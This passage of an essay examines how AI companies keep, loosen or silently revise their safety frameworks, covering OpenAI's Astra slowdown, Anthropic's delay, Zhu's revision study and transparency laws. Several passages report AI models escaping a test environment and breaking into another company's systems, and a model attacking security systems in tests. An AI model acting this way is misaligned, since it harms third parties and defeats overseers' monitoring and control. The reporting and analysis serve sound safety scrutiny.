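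3. Keeping the pledge would then cost 30 in lost revenue and lost ground.
4. Revising it instead would cost 8 in reputation.

Before a model reaches the threshold, a pledge that the company will keep has an expected value of 10 − (0.2 × 30) = 4, where 10 is the gain in trust, 0.2 is the chance of reaching the threshold, and 30 is the loss from keeping the pledge if that happens. This is better than making no pledge, so the company makes one and intends to keep it. If a model then reaches the threshold, the company has already gained the 10 in trust. It would lose 30 by keeping its word and only 8 by revising the pledge, so it revises the pledge.

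A more cynical company would foresee this and value the pledge at 10 − (0.2 × 8) = 8.4, more than double what the honest plan is worth. But if outsiders foresee it too, they will give no trust, and the pledge will be worth −1.6. Even a selfish company would then want a way to bind itself, because only a pledge it cannot escape will earn the trust and be worth 4 again.

The result depends on the numbers, and several changes would reverse it:

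- If the safeguards are nearly ready, keeping the pledge may cost only 5. The company keeps it.
- If a regulator fines the company 25 for revising, revision costs 33 in total. The company keeps the pledge.
- If the company's leaders care about the harm they would avoid and value it at 25, keeping the pledge costs them a net 5. They keep it.
- If nobody will believe the company's later pledges, it loses a further 4 for every year in which it could have made a credible one. Over six years this raises the cost of revising to 32, and the company keeps its word. Leaders who look only two years ahead would put the cost at 16 and revise.

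Reputation restrains people who expect to need it for a long time. Many AI executives expect their technology to transform the world within a few years, so concern for their companies' reputations may restrain them less.

An honest company would not make the pledge if the chance of having to act on it were above one in three. A company that expects to revise its pledge also has a reason to do so early, while the public is less attentive. If revising early carries a penalty of 3 and revising later a penalty of 8, revising early is better once the chance of having to revise later exceeds 37.5%. So one would expect loosenings to cluster when models are getting close to a threshold but have not clearly reached it.

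Honest learning would produce the same cluster of revisions, because people study a rule most closely when it is about to apply to them. In the example, the company knew from the start that keeping the pledge might cost 30. If it had learned later that the cost was really 60, a revision might be sensible. An outsider who sees only the date of the revision cannot tell which of these happened.

The example is a problem for the lenient reading because the company dropped a pledge that was worth making and that it could have kept. Shunters were in a somewhat different position because British Rail had not given them anything in exchange for a promise, though they may well have meant to obey the rule in the morning and broken it by noon.

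### A game between two companies

So far the company has had no rivals. Now suppose that two companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard or loosen it. Each cell shows A's payoff first and B's second. These numbers are also invented.

| | B keeps | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A loosens** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps its safeguard, A gets 8 by loosening its own and 6 by keeping it. If B loosens, A gets 3 by loosening and 1 by keeping. So A loosens whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by both keeping their safeguards. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the most favorable case for Anthropic's argument that pausing alone is futile.

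The AI industry may not be playing this game, since a fairly small change in the payoffs produces a different one. Suppose a company that loosens alone gets 5 instead of 8, because good researchers and cautious customers go to its rival. Now A does best by keeping its safeguard if B keeps its own (6 rather than 5) and by loosening if B loosens (3 rather than 1). The companies can settle at 6 each or 3 each, depending on what each expects the other to do.

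Amodei believes he can change the payoffs in roughly this way. He says many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that a commercial race to the bottom is also very real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice partly to get hired, which would mislead the other company. He also thinks the "top" Anthropic is racing towards falls far short of what safety requires.

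Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. In the first game, a clause like this could help keep safeguards in place. If B knows that A will quickly respond by dropping its safeguard too, B can expect to get 3 instead of 8 from dropping its own, so keeping it for 6 looks better.

The threat works only if B cares about A's response, and a reckless company may not. The clause also covers only releases, so a rival that built a dangerous system and used it only internally would not trigger it. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the other developer, but this still ties its safeguards to that developer's. If every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one would set the baseline, and the others would stay somewhere above it. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about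 Astra in August and September 2026, even though it had an expensive safeguard to pay for.

The companies have recently begun to discuss a more direct solution. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures.

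Shared numbers would help each company check that the other was holding back, as both need to do in the second game. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models more capable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls for companies to act collectively and for government measures that "shift incentives".

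### Pledges under commercial pressure

Anthropic loosened a security requirement shortly before a model release in May 2025, as the model of a single company would predict. Version 2.2 of its policy, which dropped the requirement to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, took effect on 14 May, eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out. The new version defined these insiders broadly, as people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic presented the change as minor, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exemption covered.

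Anthropic could have delayed the launch until it met the old standard, and changing the text was surely easier. But Karnofsky considered the protection that standard required unrealistic in the time available, and Anthropic put the rest of an expensive package in place. The episode is consistent with both the invented numbers and a company correcting an overambitious sentence when it finally had to apply it. The correction would have looked better if Anthropic had made it earlier, rather than a week before a launch.

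In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

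Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mainly from public documents. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and Mistral, which received a failing grade, complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Still, the claim about pause commitments does not depend much on the grades. Four competitors loosened the same kind of promise, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. They may also have each learned that the promise was badly designed, or copied one another.

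The chemical industry has better data on voluntary pledges. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety but had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

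Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using records of toxic emissions from American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that the worst performers had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, and nothing forced them to improve once they had joined.

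Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied the same programme up to 2001 and also found that membership raised pollution relative to similar plants outside it. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut accidents by roughly two thirds. A possible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, AI companies will keep some pledges quite well without penalties, and the pledges to worry about are those that mainly protect people outside the company.

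### OpenAI's slowdown over Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. This triggered one of OpenAI's most demanding commitments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of its own model's capabilities.

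"Slowed down" covers several different measures, some of which began before that date. OpenAI's posts of August and September describe these:

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Runs of advanced models on its research computers that could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the Hugging Face break-in in July until it had cleared each type of work |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | Two weeks |
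| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August |
| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | From 7 August until the work met them; much was still waiting on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Training and testing that met the new controls continued, and OpenAI gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems. The two-week pause also came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, an accident that showed OpenAI what could happen, so the framework was not the only reason for the pause.

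After the accident, OpenAI seems to have become willing to put more resources into monitoring. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Pachocki told reporters that the model that escaped was not being monitored because OpenAI had underestimated it (covered by Constantin). OpenAI has since accepted the computing overhead of roughly 20% mentioned earlier. When the new system raises its most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

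OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

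The framework permits such a release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judged that they did. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, giving the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. These improvements are large, but they still leave about one disguised request in twelve for the other layers of protection to catch, and OpenAI both ran the tests and decided what was sufficient.

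This is some evidence against the theory that companies revise pledges when they come due. OpenAI could have argued that the evidence on Astra was inconclusive, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, or rewritten the threshold first. Instead, it acted on a possibility. Yet doing so took weeks of delay and some computing, which is closer to 5 than to 30 in the invented example. Weakening the framework a few weeks after a break-in by its own models would also have done unusual damage to OpenAI's reputation. The episode therefore shows that a written threshold can slow a company down for about a month, but nobody yet knows whether it could do so for a year.

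OpenAI promised on 18 August to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. By 28 September, it had set out early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for the evidence it should have before continuing a major training run, but was still "working on a framework" to codify them. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how OpenAI contains, tests and monitors its models.

OpenAI appears not to have published its new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, more than three months after promising it. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI will turn its stricter practice into a commitment or give itself more latitude.

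### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced a delay in Anthropic's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Several headlines on 30 November instead described the announcement as a pause in releasing models. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) adds that the delay does not cover the rest of the company's research and development.

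This goes further than holding back a finished product because it delays every later stage of the new model. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models (Nolan). No threshold in its policy required any of this, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. It is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's slowdown, but it gives less support to the claim that written commitments work.

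Anthropic still faced considerable outside pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition had publicly declared that it was not a safe AI developer. Continuing as before therefore also had drawbacks for Anthropic, which recruits on its reputation for caution.

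Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, at $106.45. A week earlier they had dipped below their offer price of $83, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One day's trading is not enough to show whether investors were rewarding the delay, because the shares had traded for less than two weeks and were already volatile, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

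The rise makes the delay a less impressive sacrifice, although Amodei could not have known how the market would react. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to do the right thing. Mowshowitz concludes that it does so only sometimes.

Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on the comparison. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then, but a company that loses six weeks a year still progresses much faster than it used to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

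Amodei's essay also calls for a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period of its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Amodei calls it an experiment and a small first step. The difference between the two periods roughly measures how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

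## What outsiders can see

Workers mostly do not break rules in secret, and when companies revise their commitments, only the text is public.

Workarounds are often well known to the people who do the job but not to those who wrote the rule. Anyone on the ward could see the nurses' spare barcodes, and members of the Dutch squadron knew their own routines, including those outsiders could not see.

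Anyone can read the latest version of an AI company's safety framework on its website. But to learn what has changed, a reader must compare two long documents line by line or rely on the company's own account of the revision.

| | A nurse's workaround | An AI company's revision |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule | Stays the same | Changes, and the new text is public |
| The change | Colleagues see it; managers may not | Anyone with both versions can find it |
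| The reason | Colleagues can usually guess it | Outsiders know what the company tells them |
| What people now do | Colleagues see it | Staff see it; outsiders mostly cannot |

In both cases insiders know more than outsiders, but a hospital manager can walk onto the ward and look. Outsiders to an AI company, who include most of the people its safeguards are meant to protect, have no such access.

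### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of a revision a reader could learn from the company's own account. Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to collect every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published to explain each revision. Seven of the companies had revised their frameworks at least once, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve of those pairs, as follows:

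1. Find every commitment in the older version, meaning any statement in which the company commits itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must", "will" or only "may".
2. Look for its counterpart in the newer version, then look for new commitments that have no predecessor.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is material if it alters the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength does not count.
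4. Record whether the company strengthened, weakened, removed or added the commitment, or moved it to another document. A change in both directions counts as a weakening.
5. Ask whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Zhu counts a change as announced if the reader would learn both things. Meta's 2026 revision is an example. Meta had said in its framework that it would not release a model at the "high" risk threshold, and it states in the changelog that this became "Deploy with mitigations".

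A change is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what changed or in which direction. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how to improve its framework, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the interval doubled.

A change is silent if the account mentions neither the change nor the group it belongs to. OpenAI's first framework promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The second leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this change.

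A patient reader can find a silent change, in this sense, by comparing the two documents, but few people have the patience. The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

### The calculation for version 3.0

Zhu's silent revision rate comes in two forms. The strict one counts partly announced changes as silent and the lenient one does not:

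- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent, so:

- Strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 58 ÷ 86 ≈ 67%
- Lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 ≈ 31%

These figures are high for such an open revision. Anthropic described it in more than 14,000 words. It said that it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but not that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

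The old policy also required a full assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. It defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods). When Anthropic announced its new schedule for risk reports, it did not mention that it had removed this trigger.

Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. No other company in the study has published any. One innocent explanation for the missing redline is that Anthropic restructured the document so thoroughly that a redline would have marked almost all of it as changed.

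### Results across the companies

Eight of the twelve pairs came with some account of the revision:

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
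| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | **392** | **64%** | **30%** |

The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions and so has no rate.

The rates depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments, and treating a section as announced if the company announced any change in it, lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

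Longer accounts were not much better than short ones. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, with a correlation of −0.58, which Zhu emphasizes. But bigger revisions need more items, and when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes, the correlation shrinks to −0.13. These correlations are at most suggestive because they come from only eight revisions.

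The redlines give clearer evidence. Zhu also traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marks all five, but a reader who had only Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed two on the strict measure.

Zhu also found that, across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision alone. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, those 230 changes would make up just under half of the total. So companies mostly loosened the existing commitments they changed, but their frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall.

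Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict measure, 70% of them were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. The full breakdown shows where the difference comes from:

| | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakenings (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthenings (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |

Companies failed to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but they more often described weakenings vaguely. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, it dropped the number and compared progress with "historical rates", but it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

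Weakenings were less visible than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If each were equally likely to be the less visible, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would occur about 3.5% of the time. Some of the seven are weak evidence, though. OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings, and the gap in Anthropic's version 3.0 was two percentage points. The widest gap was in Google DeepMind's version 3.1, which had the best strict rate of the eight. In its account of that revision, the company fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

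### How far to trust the numbers

Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows one by one and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. When repeated runs of the model disagreed with the results, Zhu re-examined 249 rows. Every independent check on Zhu's judgement came from another language model, and no second person has coded any of the rows. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. Because Claude helped assess Anthropic, a check by people or by another company's model would be welcome, although Anthropic's results are not unusually favourable.

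Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on the direction of each change. Agreement on whether the company had announced the changes was only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was fully or only partly announced.

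The strict rate is much more robust than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Companies' accounts probably fully identify only about a third of material changes. How many they omit altogether depends heavily on how generously one reads a vague sentence.

Nobody has calculated the same rate for hospital procedures or banking rules, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. A change that Zhu counts as a weakening can also be a sensible correction.

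### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, Diane Vaughan's term, from her work on *Challenger*, for what happens when specialists each see their own part of an organisation and nobody sees the whole. In the case of a safety framework, the people who write the changelog would know which changes they meant to make. They would describe the revision by theme, as they remember it, and overlook individual commitments that changed along the way. The changelog would then be incomplete even though nobody had hidden anything.

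Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, and Nils Brunsson later called a similar pattern organised hypocrisy. On this account, organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them. An organisation that decouples in this way would publicise the commitments it adds and say less about those it loosens.

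Structural secrecy accounts well for the one-third of changes that companies mentioned only as part of a group. It does not explain why weakenings should be less visible than strengthenings, because a forgetful author should omit both equally often. Decoupling predicts that difference, and Zhu concludes that it better fits the tendency to leave weakenings unmentioned.

This pattern could arise without anyone meaning to conceal anything. Zhu points out that the people who write changelogs may be advocates of the new measures. Someone who has spent six months designing a risk report will want to describe it, and may not think the clause it replaced is worth a line.

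The evidence for decoupling is also indirect. Meyer and Rowan wrote about the gap between policy and conduct, whereas Zhu compares one document with another. How accurately a company describes its revision does not establish whether it follows the new text.

### Emissions targets that disappeared

Climate pledges offer a longer record of companies quietly dropping promises. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) looked at 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020. They found that 88 had missed their targets and another 320, or 31% of the total, had stopped mentioning theirs.

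One example is the airline Finnair, whose 2020 climate target was missing from its financial statements when 2020 arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

The media covered only three of the 88 failures. According to Lu (2025), the researchers found no significant change in stock prices, the tone of media coverage or companies' environmental scores after a failure. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved media sentiment and environmental ratings, according to an online summary of *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*.

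In the invented safety-pledge example, a company lost 8 in reputation by revising its pledge. With emissions targets, the real penalty looks close to zero, and the companies seem to have kept whatever they gained from announcing them. Investors may not have reacted because they never believed the targets or never cared about them, but either explanation gives little more reason to hope that reputation will keep pledges in force.

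An emissions target has a number and a date, so it ought to be easier to check than an if-then commitment with a disputed threshold. But over a thousand companies had emissions targets, while only about a dozen have safety frameworks, and journalists, watchdogs and rivals read what each of those dozen publishes. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, TIME and Engadget covered it within days. The same revision also made 27 silent changes, which are closer to Finnair's case.

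### What the law requires when a framework changes

Companies used to decide for themselves what to publish about a revision. This is no longer true in California, or in the European Union for companies that sign its code, and it will soon change in New York.

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the modified version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if it describes what it has removed and why.

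The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other independent experts, requires slightly more of its signatories. They must record every update in a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. Signing is optional, since companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026.

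New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's wording on the duty to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

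| | California | EU Code | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A material modification | Any update | A material modification |
| What the company must provide | New text and a justification | New text and a changelog saying how and why | New text and a justification |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after internal approval | 30 days |
| Who gets it | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office, unredacted; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public, with redactions |
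| Regular review | At least yearly | At least every 12 months | At least yearly |

Europe's regulator therefore sees more than the public does, while the American states rely on what companies publish. New York's new AI office may also decide to have companies send it their frameworks.

Anthropic published its exemption for sophisticated insiders when the exemption took effect, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Read literally, the 30-day limit in the American rules would let a company in that position release the model first and explain the new standard three weeks later.

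Both states also require a company to comply with its own framework. In New York, failing to do so can bring a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Loosening the framework beforehand requires only a published justification. This gives a company another reason to revise a commitment that is about to become inconvenient instead of breaking it. Lawmakers could hardly have avoided this entirely, since a law that froze every framework in its first version would also preserve its mistakes, and companies would promise as little as possible.

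So far, little evidence suggests that the duty to justify has made revisions easier to follow. In Zhu's data, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% for the five completed since. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse, but they don't suggest that it helped. Zhu also found no account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which contained 44 material changes. Whether xAI had to justify the revision publicly depends on what counts as a material modification of a whole framework, and California's law does not define the term.

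### What a justification leaves out

A company can explain honestly, thoughtfully and at length why it changed its framework without saying what it changed. "One company cannot achieve this level of security alone" is a reason for loosening a security commitment, but readers still need to know which commitments the company loosened and by how much.

Anthropic's compliance document is a small example of the problem. Its changelog for 2 March 2026 records that Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories to fit its evolving threat models and capability assessments. The changelog does not give the old or new tiers, or show whether a model would now reach them sooner or later. Readers could not work this out themselves, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the document from the hosting site by the time Zhu collected the documents.

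Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment, and whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. For Microsoft's review of its framework, the entry might be: "Interval between reviews: was six months, now up to twelve. Weaker." This fits on one line and is more informative than the phrase about adjusting the cadence.

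For a revision the size of version 3.0, the list would have 86 entries. Writing it would not be much work for a company that has just negotiated every change internally, and a language model could produce a first draft, as one did for Zhu. A harder problem is that the company would decide which changes were material and whether each one strengthened or weakened a commitment, so it could call a weakening a clarification. But anyone could check that claim against the two texts, and both American laws forbid materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

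A redline would meet Zhu's proposed duty automatically and leave the company less room for spin, but it also marks trivial edits. Of the 15 marked passages in Anthropic's redline for version 3.1, six were editorial. Anthropic also did not explain in any of its texts whether two of the five material changes tightened or loosened its commitments. Publishing both the list and the redline is probably best, because readers could use the list as a guide and check it against the redline.

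AEI's report defends transparency laws on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Requiring companies to list changes to their frameworks fits that argument well, because companies would still decide what the frameworks contain. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. A list of changes would help with the checking, because an auditor who checks a company against only its current framework will accept every earlier silent change as part of the standard. Each change can then become a precedent for the next, as NASA's accepted anomalies did.

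Even a complete list would describe only the text. Outsiders can see little of what staff do under the new version, and the law gives officials more access than the public gets. California requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York will require the same, but it exempts those assessments and companies' reports of serious safety incidents from its public-records law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) criticises this exemption in its headline.

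The EU's code has the strongest written requirements. At least once a year, companies that sign it must assess whether they have followed their own frameworks and record any instance in which they did not, with the reasons. Requiring those reasons is close to asking a nurse why she wears the barcodes on her sleeve. But the code's publication duty covers only summaries of frameworks and model reports, so the public may never read the reasons.

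## Stakes and learning from experience

Hale and Borys's second view of rules, as know-how that operators develop as they work, assumes that operators can see how their adaptations turn out and have a reason to care. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong medicine may find out within hours, but an AI company that relaxes its security may not find out for years, if ever, that a foreign government has copied its model. Executives are usually less able than frontline workers to see the results of their decisions and have less reason to care about them, though the difference is less clear than it first looks.

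### Who gets hurt

Shunters who stepped between wagons risked their own lives, as did the divers who disobeyed orders on Piper Alpha. But many operators, such as nurses who skip barcode checks on medication, put other people in danger.

Pilots share the danger with everyone on board, and sometimes with people on the ground. In March 2000, the pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The plane crashed through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that such "slam dunk" landings had worked there before.

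The pilots picked up a bad habit even though they had every reason to want a safe landing, and the shunters went between the wagons despite the risk of being crushed. Sharing the danger gives people a motive to be careful, but they still have to recognise the danger.

A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would probably kill executives too. But many of the disasters that safety frameworks address are smaller, such as a biological attack on one city, and most of the victims would be strangers to those executives. When OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026, they broke into another company's systems.

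On this point an executive is more like a nurse than a shunter. But a nurse usually endangers one patient at a time, who is in front of her, while an executive may endanger a very large number of people he will never meet.

The stakes also vary a great deal within a single framework. Microsoft's change from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve carries far less risk than a decision to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If twelve months proves too long, Microsoft can go back to six, so it would be wrong to treat every such edit as a catastrophic risk.

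Even so, a modest clause can become more important over time. Anthropic's move from testing its models every three months to every six looked like a minor administrative change in 2024, but the faster the models improve, the more likely one of them is to cross a dangerous threshold between tests.

### Twenty safe releases

A company might argue that it can relax its safety commitments because it has released twenty models without a catastrophe. Anthropic did not defend version 3.0 this way, but the thought is natural and may influence people who never write it down. How much do twenty safe releases prove?

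Statisticians have a simple method for this kind of problem:

1. Let *p* be the chance of an accident on each trial. Assume that *p* is the same every time and that the trials are independent.
2. The chance of getting through *n* trials without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. Find the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true risk were any higher, a clean record would be a surprise. This value is the 95% upper bound.
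4. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. They advised using it only for more than 30 cases.

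For an operator who has taken a shortcut 10,000 times without an accident, the upper bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. For a company that has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the sample is too small for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 13.9%, so its record is compatible with a catastrophe on about one release in seven.

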